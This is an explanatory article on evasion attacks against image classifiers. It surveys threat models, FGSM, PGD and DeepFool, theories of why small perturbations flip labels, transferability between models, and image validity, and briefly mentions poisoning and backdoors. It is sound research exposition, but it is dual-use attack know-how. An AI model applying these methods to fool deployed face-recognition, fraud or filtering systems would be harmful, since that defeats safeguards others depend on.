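# Evasion attacks on deployed image classifiers: how repeated small changes find the decision boundary and undermine the integrity of predictions

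## Image classifiers, their decision boundaries and attacks on inputs

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model return a wrong answer. An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and a change too slight for a person to notice can make it return the wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a photograph that still shows a panda after the change but receives a different label. Image classifiers are used to check faces against identity documents, read road signs and flag fraudulent web pages, and somebody may gain from a wrong label in these uses. The study of such attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

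### From pixel values to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Programmers often divide these values by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) uses images of handwritten digits scaled this way, each with 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a small change to the picture moves the point a short distance.

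A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) denotes this function by f, which maps a vector of m pixel values to one of the labels 1 to k. A neural network first computes a score for every label, often scaled so that the scores add up to 1, and then returns the label with the highest score. If a photograph scores 0.48 for cat, 0.41 for fox and 0.11 for dog, the network returns "cat". It would also return "cat" if the cat score were 0.98, so someone who sees only the label cannot tell the two cases apart.

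The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another, which is to say where the two highest scores tie. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, take the highest score among the wrong labels and subtract the score of the true label k:

max f_l(x) − f_k(x), over all labels l other than k

For the cat, this gives 0.41 − 0.48 = −0.07. The result is negative while the label is correct, zero on the boundary and positive beyond it. It measures the gap between scores, so it does not show how many pixels would have to change to reach the boundary, or by how much. In a neural network, the scores change gradually as the pixel values change, but the label changes only at the boundary. Two pictures on opposite sides of the boundary can therefore be nearly identical and get different labels.

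### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between a changed image and the original. Researchers measure its size with a norm, which turns all the differences into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points, and equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use under the chosen norm.

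Many papers set ε at 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. A pixel value stored as 128 may then end up anywhere between 120 and 136, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. A value stored as 3 can fall only to 0, because brightness cannot be negative. Every value may change by the full ε at once, which in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same ℓ2 norm, 1.73, since its three values each move by 1, but under the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest change possible. A limit on the size of a change therefore means little without its norm, and an ℓ2 limit means little without the size of the image. Biggio and Roli give this warning about pictures from a humanoid robot, the iCub, whose classifier mistook a bottle of laundry detergent for a cup. In those pictures the changes were barely visible even at ℓ2 distances above 150 to 200.

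An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. The definition doesn't require the smallest possible change, although Biggio and Roli find that many people assume it does. An attacker who can see or estimate the classifier's scores has good reason to go past the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can catch an input that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly, and they recommend using all of the allowed change to make the classifier confident in the wrong label.

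### Any wrong label, or one in particular

In an untargeted attack any label other than the right one will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance: the cat must come out as "fox", and "dog" counts as a failure. (Older security papers sometimes use "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or a particular set of inputs, and Biggio and Roli speak of "error-specific" attacks to avoid the clash.)

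The second task is much harder, and Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured one reason why. For each test image, they chose a target label at random and fixed a direction, which sets whether each pixel value goes up or down. They then changed all the values by the same amount, increasing it until it reached the full brightness range. When the direction came from a picture of an unrelated class, the classifier assigned the target label at some point in 21% of trials on a dataset with ten labels, 3.6% with a hundred labels, and 0.5% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has a thousand. Directions from a picture of the target class did better, at 39%, 12% and 10%. Yuan and colleagues used a different network for ImageNet, so the number of labels may not explain the whole drop. The trials did not limit the attacker to small changes, and the success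 rates would be no higher if they had.

### When the attacker acts, and with what knowledge

An attacker can interfere with a classifier during or after training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call interference during training poisoning. The attacker might add false examples to the training data, change their labels or tamper with the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These attacks change the classifier itself, whereas an evasion attack changes only the input. A backdoor attack does both. The attacker first trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a mark that makes it classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and later presents an image with that mark.

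Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the architecture and parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. Few outsiders have this knowledge, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show how badly a model can fail in the worst case. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the answers that the model returns to anyone who submits an image. Black-box attackers can also attempt a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge and try the result on the real target.

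The term "black-box" somewhat overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli observe that even this attacker knows what the classifier is for and that its inputs are pixels, and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on. Suya (2023), in *SoK*, sorts black-box attacks by how detailed the feedback is, whether the attacker can submit queries interactively, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's other data. In score-based attacks, the service returns its confidence scores; in hard-label (or decision-based) attacks, it returns only the top label. In an intermediate setting, the service returns scores for its few best guesses. Suya's attack improved on earlier ones in that setting but still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. This is probably because researchers have worked less on methods that use the extra scores, which cannot have made the problem harder,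 since the best-scoring guess is the label.

Label-only access has become the standard test condition for attacks on deployed systems. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) treats it as the most realistic threat model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that operators of commercial and medical systems often withhold confidence scores because of privacy rules or the limits of mobile hardware. Other services do publish scores, and attackers will use them, but any working classifier must return at least a label.

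### One image and many altered copies

A query is one input submitted to the classifier together with the answer it returns. One query reveals little, but an attacker can learn where the boundary runs near a picture by running a perturbation sweep, which is a long series of queries using copies of that picture, each altered slightly differently, to see which alterations flip the label. Research papers call these attacks query-based, and Liu and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that rely on the target's answers alone, without a substitute model.

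In the basic threat model, the attacker has one image that the classifier labels correctly, submits changed copies of it and reads the label returned for each. The attacker has no access to the training data or the weights. Yuan and colleagues add two limits, a maximum distance ε from the original image and a maximum number of queries Q. The attack succeeds if, within Q queries, it finds an image within ε of the original that the classifier labels wrongly or, in a targeted attack, gives the chosen wrong label. For targeted attacks, they also give the attacker at least one genuine image of the target class. The attacker's access stays the same if the classifier has a defence.

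The budget stands in for the requirement that the changed image still serve the attacker's purpose. Anyone can get a picture past a filter by painting it black, but nobody gains by it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes the same point about junk mail, where a spammer will not rewrite a message so heavily that it stops selling the product. A norm captures this requirement only roughly, but a computer can check it millions of times without human review. A successful attack damages the integrity of the classifier's answers, while the service keeps running and no secrets have to leak.

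### From spam filters to neural networks

Early work on evasion dealt with text. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and worked out the smallest set of changes that would get a given spam message through. Their adversary knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and gave their adversary only the filter's verdicts, one message that it blocked and one that it let through. They studied linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message. For features that vary continuously, they proved that an adversary can use binary search to find the boundary and get as close as desired to the smallest evasive change with a manageable number of queries. This was in effect a perturbation sweep. For their experiments they trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail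 messages and searched by adding and removing words. More than half of the completed searches came within 17% of the smallest possible change. The searches were slow, with medians from about 9,000 to 261,000 queries depending on the filter and the word list. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search failed to find a single word that changed the verdict.

Nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, seemed safer for a while. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 test in which the strongest evasion strategy fooled a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in only 0.025% of cases. That strategy suited linear classifiers, so the result was weak evidence about attacks designed for nonlinear ones. Biggio and colleagues built such an attack by following the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. They altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier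 read it as "7", though it barely looked like one. They also evaded nonlinear PDF detectors, of which neural networks were the hardest to evade until the attack also imitated harmless files. In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar method while studying what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label and, according to Biggio and Roli, expected it to visibly alter the objects or the background. Instead, an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two steps on the scale of 255, made the network AlexNet label pictures "ostrich" that it had previously labelled correctly. Random noise was far less effective. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, while much fainter perturbations computed for the particular network reduced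 its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described the changes behind them as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and proposed that the networks were vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

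## Why a small change to an image can flip the label

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows how thousands of tiny changes can together flip the label. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number, called a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. The score is w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the list of weights. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other, so the decision boundary is the set of images with a score of zero.

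### The arithmetic of a linear score

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the picture shows. If δ has an ℓ2 norm of t, the change is at most t‖w‖₂, and it reaches that maximum only when δ points along w or directly against it. The shortest route to the boundary therefore follows w, and its length is the value of t at which t‖w‖₂ equals the size of the score:

distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

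To lower the score as far as possible under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker subtracts ε from each value with a positive weight and adds ε to each value with a negative one. Each value then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, which gives

largest score change = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of all the weights.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and ε is 8/255. The worst perturbation then changes the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the changes cancel out. A sum of d terms of equal size and random sign is typically about √d times the size of one term, so the score moves by only about 0.012. The worst perturbation therefore moves the score about √d times as far, which here is 388 times.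 Yet the two perturbations are the same size in both the ℓ∞ norm (8/255) and the ℓ2 norm (12.2).

If the photograph scores 2, an attacker who knows the weights can flip its label by moving each value less than four steps on the scale of 255. If the attacker instead raised or lowered the values at random, each would typically have to move by more than five times the full brightness range. A classifier that usually labels images with random noise correctly may therefore have a boundary very close to the original image. For the same reason, training on noise helps little. Goodfellow and colleagues, who gave this linear argument in 2014, trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added. Perturbations in a chosen direction still caused errors on 86% to 90% of test images, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

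Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can have adversarial examples by attacking one that told 3s from 7s, which raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They needed an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, because those pictures have only 784 values, and with fewer values to add up, each has to change by more. A change that large is easy to see but doesn't stop a person reading the digit. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that linear models have no adversarial examples at all, because the score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so a picture may start too far from the boundary for a fixed ε to reach it. The 3s and 7s contradict that conclusion, but some pictures could be that far away. In the example above, a photograph whose bright areas happened to match the positive weights could score in the tens, and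 changing the score by 4.7 would not flip the label.

### Finding the direction in a deep network

The score of a deep network is not a linear function of the pixels, but close to any given picture a linear function approximates it:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes, and it takes the place of the weights w. If f is the current label's score minus a rival's, both formulas carry over as estimates, which are good only while the gradient stays roughly the same between the original image and the changed one. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and its gradient changes abruptly at the borders between them.

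An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient by backpropagation, the procedure that training itself uses to work out how to adjust the weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

η is the perturbation, θ is the network's parameters, and J is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes how the loss depends on each pixel value, and keeps only the signs. The attacker then raises each pixel value by ε where the sign is positive and lowers it by ε where the sign is negative, as in the linear case. A final step, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls value-clipping, brings any value below black or above white back into range. On small colour pictures, with an ε of 0.1, this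 single-step attack produced an error rate of 87%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

A larger step does not always cause many more errors. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for step sizes (ε) from 2 to 32 on the 255-point pixel scale. The sixteenfold increase in step size made little difference, probably because the gradient at the original image does not accurately predict the effect of larger changes.

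Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

In each round the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L at the current picture and moves every value by α, which is smaller than ε. The projection Π then pulls back any value more than ε from the original. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used 50 steps of ε/4 and restarted the search five times, since one starting point may fail where another succeeds. Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, show how close the boundaries are. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran a targeted attack of 100 steps on a network that labelled 94% of the unaltered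 test pictures correctly. Under attack this fell to 66.5% at an ε of 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 8/255.

These two methods start from a budget and look for an error within it, whereas DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. It estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival label by dividing the current label's lead by the ℓ2 norm of that lead's gradient, a formula that is exact when the scores are linear. Suppose "cat" leads "fox" by 0.6 with a gradient norm of 0.3, and leads "dog" by 0.9 with a gradient norm of 0.9. The estimated distances are 2 and 1, so the boundary with "dog" is nearer even though "fox" has the higher score. DeepFool moves the picture to that estimated boundary and checks the label. If the label hasn't changed because the real boundary curves away from the estimate, it computes new gradients and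 repeats. A slight overshoot then carries the picture across the boundary. The method works because boundaries curve only slightly near ordinary pictures, as Stevinson and colleagues note from earlier research.

### Are networks too linear?

An attacker can use the gradient to find the boundary, but researchers still disagree about why training leaves the boundary so close to ordinary pictures.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these label flips to the near-linear components that engineers use in networks because they are easy to train. When they changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts, ε, along the signs of the gradient, the scores for the ten labels changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This was evidence against an earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets. Averaging twelve networks did not help much, as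 an attack on the whole group still caused a 91% error rate. A less linear type of network, whose confidence drops as inputs move away from a central pattern, had a 55% error rate, but its average confidence in its errors was only 1.2%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by calculating where a network passes from one linear region to the next along a line between two images. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more region borders than a line in a random direction. The paper describes the explanation's basic assumption as falsified. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that PGD would have little advantage over a single-step attack if networks were linear within the perturbation budget.

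Both points rule out exact linearity, but a weaker version of the account is consistent with them. An attack needs only that small gains mostly add up, and they can do so across many regions with different slopes. A bigger problem is that the account doesn't explain why a trained network's slopes are so steep compared with its scores.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the steep directions are useful for predicting the label. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an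 attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful feature that doesn't meet this second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so a network will rely on both kinds. People don't notice the non-robust features, which may be faint patterns spread over many pixels.

To test this, they chose a new label for each training picture, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label, and stored it under the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this collection and tested the network on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

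| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because in that version every cat might be labeled "deer", so a network that learned what cats look like would call the test cats "deer" and be wrong. It could get the right answers only by learning from the perturbations. This version also answers the criticism that perturbations in the random version may carry a faint trace of the new class's visible features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, they got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect is real, though the second figure is ten points lower than in the original experiment.

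However, some adversarial examples contain no such features. Preetum Nakkiran showed this in 2019 by designing perturbations that fool one network but not others of the same type. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with examples of this kind, which they call adversarial bugs, and the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. After the small random rotations, crops and colour shifts used in training, 86% of the bugs went back to the correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

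To measure how common the bugs are, Crawford and colleagues compared the outputs of four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, before and after each attack. At an ε of 1/255, 64% of successful attacks shifted those networks' output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. At 8/255, the budget most papers use, only 0.2% did, so nearly every successful attack on this network changed patterns that other networks also rely on. This supports Ilyas and colleagues, at least for gradient attacks on small pictures.

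Their other main experiment had a more mixed result. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain only the features used by a network hardened by training on attacked images, then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network labelled 42% of pictures correctly under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it labelled only 2% correctly, while the hardened network reached 62%. They attribute this to the new network building non-robust features out of the robust ones. If so, non-robust features are partly a product of how networks learn, and cleaning the data cannot remove them.

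### Geometry in many dimensions

Other explanations start from the shape of high-dimensional space. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to identify which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and shared a centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, one network made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere nevertheless found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

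"Adversarial Spheres" proves that any classifier separating two concentric high-dimensional spheres with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to typical points. In n dimensions, if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate has to fall below two in a million. This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator, so even a small patch of errors around a pole extends close to most points. However, a simpler network whose design suited the problem learned a perfect boundary when it had enough data, and had no adversarial examples.

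Pictures don't lie on spheres, so Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked out a similar result for a cube in which each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either mislabelled already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

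1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the class clusters, and equals 1 if its pictures fill the cube evenly. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, d, but the cube's diagonal grows as √d, so in a large picture the guaranteed ε is tiny relative to the diagonal.

The weak point of the bound is U, which can be very large. If the pictures in a class evenly fill a smaller cube in which each of the 150,528 values covers 99% of its normal range, U is about 10⁶⁵⁷. Even with an ε of 12.2, the largest ℓ2 norm that a budget of 8/255 allows, the formula then gives a number far below zero and so guarantees nothing. Real photographs cluster much more tightly, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues also found the bound weak for the ℓ∞ norm, and they argue that the distribution of the data matters more than its dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence*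 (2026) likewise concludes that this geometry probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

Dimension seems to matter for the networks that people train in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input values rises, in both standard and hardened networks of several designs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist even in various image networks with random weights. Those networks have learned nothing from data, so predictive features cannot be the whole explanation.

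Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and changed it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated in how many directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real pictures of one class varied in only 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture, including pictures of dogs and aeroplanes. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, down to about 250. But part of this pattern may come from the method. If a network classifies noise as a cat after a tiny change, the images collected will vary almost as much as the noise they started from. In that case, a high dimension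 and a nearby boundary are nearly the same measurement, so neither can cause the other.

### Features that share directions

A network often needs to represent more features than its internal layers have dimensions. It can do this by giving features directions that are not at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. A change to one feature then slightly affects the others. In ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many in a combination that never occurs naturally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

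Gorton and Lewis trained networks to represent 100 artificial features with only 20 internal units. Networks with more superposition, meaning more features packed into each dimension, were generally more vulnerable to attack. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image network, images attacked with PGD, which repeats small changes, activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as unaltered images did, while images attacked with the single-step method activated hardly any more. But Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

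Stevinson and colleagues came closer to such a test by calculating the best perturbation for a small linear network from the directions that represent the classes. Their calculation uses the same linear argument, but traces the weights back to the overlaps between classes. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

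They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect classes other than its starting point and target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But the two-dimensional network labelled only 59% of normal images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one, so the theory worked best on a network too inaccurate for practical use. Strong weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to create adversarial examples.

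### Why attacks transfer between models

A transfer attack can work even if the substitute and the target have little in common. In the linear example, suppose two classifiers have weights of the same size, and the signs of these weights agree for 55% of the pixel values. A perturbation designed for the first classifier then moves the second's score by 10% of the maximum, or 0.47, which is 39 times the typical effect of a perturbation with random signs.

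Networks trained for the same task seem to make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool one network in a group of twelve, the group as a whole got 88% of them wrong. They also altered digits to fool a deep network and tested a simple linear network on the same digits. When both networks mislabelled a digit, they gave the same wrong label 85% of the time, which suggests that the deep network had learned something close to the linear solution.

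Ilyas and colleagues attribute the agreement to the data, since networks that learn from similar pictures will pick up similar non-robust features. They trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures, whose perturbations came from a network called ResNet-50. Attacks on ResNet-50 more often fooled the types that learned more from these pictures. Five is a small sample, but the adversarial bugs fit the same explanation, as they don't transfer and a new network learns nothing from them.

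In an artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues could control how similarly networks arranged their features. When the inputs were unrelated to one another, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The arrangements could differ by a rotation, because rotating all the internal directions together doesn't change the effect of each pixel. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes the same point with two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. Any attack on the pixels works equally well on both, but an attack that alters the internal values of one will typically fail on the other.

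Whether an attack built on one model also fools another depends on both models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks transferred well between models with closely related designs. Attacks built on hardened networks transferred better than those built on ordinary ones, which the paper attributes to hardened networks relying on the same meaningful parts of a picture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of classifiers that look for faked images, found that attacks transferred better between models that shared pretraining, the general training a model receives before its specific task. It also warns that a low success rate may only mean that the two models were a poor match. An operator who tests a classifier with attacks built on a single other model could easily mistake a low success rate for robustness.

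## What makes a changed image still look valid

A change that flips the label is useful to an attacker only if the image still passes as valid. This can mean that the file meets the system's format rules, such as the right file type and size; that a person sees nothing odd in the image; or that the image keeps the content the attacker needs.

Suppose someone wants to post an advertisement on a site that accepts only JPEG files. A JPEG of random static passes the format check, but it looks odd and advertises nothing. A holiday photograph saved as a PNG looks normal, but the site rejects it and it doesn't contain the advertisement. The advertisement covered in scribbles and saved as a PNG keeps its message, but it looks odd and fails the format check.

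An attack on a working service nearly always needs the right format. The other requirements depend on the attacker's aim, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attacks accordingly:

| What the picture must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | They found no convincing case |
| Keep the content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
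| Look like a genuine input of some kind | Banned visitors in disguise passing a camera and guards |
| Carry a certain kind of content | Spam images |
| Only fool the classifier | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch the boxing match for free will accept odd cropping or a wide border. The banned visitors can choose any disguise that looks like a real face, so nobody compares their picture with an original.

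### Why researchers use norms

A norm is easy for a computer to check, so researchers use a small perturbation budget as a stand-in for both appearance and content. They assume that if every pixel value stays close to the original, the picture looks the same and its original label is still correct.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested how visible such changes are. They showed each of 330 people ten bird photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. People missed nearly all of the smallest changes but spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at the usual budget of 8/255. The participants had seen examples, were looking for changes and saw each bird five times, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer.

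Two changes with the same norm can also differ in visibility. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) show photographs of an alp and a koala, each with an ℓ∞ change of 16/255. The change is easy to see on the alp but not on the koala, perhaps because fur hides noise better than a smooth surface does. The ℓ2 norm does not explain the difference either, because it is larger for the koala.

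### Shifts and rotations

Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly affects how it looks, but the norm of the change can be very large. If a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is black on the left half and white on the right, moving it one pixel to the right turns a whole column from white to black, and 672 values change by the full brightness range. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is 1, the highest possible. Its ℓ2 norm is 25.9, more than twice the largest ℓ2 norm possible within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

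*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested classifiers on pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their size. The grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of each picture, and the attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled any of them. For this simple perturbation sweep, the attacker needs only the labels the classifier returns and can list every query in advance.

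| Accuracy | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift reduced accuracy more than a gradient attack with full knowledge of the network. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary, so an attacker who follows the gradient tends to get stuck on a minor peak. Engstrom and colleagues also placed the pictures on a larger black canvas to test whether cropping caused the errors. Nothing was cut off, yet a grid search over angles and shifts still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Hardening a network against ℓ∞ changes did not help much, as the grid search left it with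 6.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on digits.

A 30-degree tilt is obvious, so many of these pictures are valid only in the sense that they keep their content. But much smaller movements also cause errors. *Lost in Translation* (2024) let an adversary choose among one-pixel shifts, and even DINOv2, the most accurate model in the comparison, gave consistent results for fewer than 63% of images.

### Lines, patches and generated changes

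A sparse attack changes few pixels but may change them completely. Researchers usually limit it with the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed values. In a patch attack, the changed pixels form one region, like a sticker on a road sign. A sticker over 5% of a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels covers about 7,500 values and can produce an ℓ2 norm of 87. That is about seven times the largest ℓ2 norm possible when each value can change by at most 8/255.

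Gilmer and colleagues tried two conspicuous changes on a digit classifier hardened against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, which other researchers had failed to break within that limit. The first attack drew a single line across the digit at a random angle and found an error after a median of six queries. The second altered only the background, meaning every pixel more than two steps from a bright one, and the classifier got every digit wrong. The digits remained readable. Raising the limit would not solve this problem, because a limit large enough to include these pictures would also include pictures of other digits.

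Some recent attacks avoid pixel noise by making changes with a generative model. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder G turns the code back into a picture. A change to the code tends to alter shapes and textures instead of scattered pixels. The rebuilt picture loses fine detail, however, so they add only the difference between two rebuilt pictures to the original:

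x′ = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

Here x₀ is the original picture, z₀ is its code and z is the altered code. The attacker searches for z using only the labels returned for x′. After 5,000 queries, the untargeted attack scored 0.992 to 0.996 on structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1. The pixel-based attack that Khine and colleagues adapted scored 0.82 to 0.98. In targeted attacks, Khine and colleagues' scores fell to between 0.91 and 0.97. These scores come from a formula and don't establish whether a person would notice the change.

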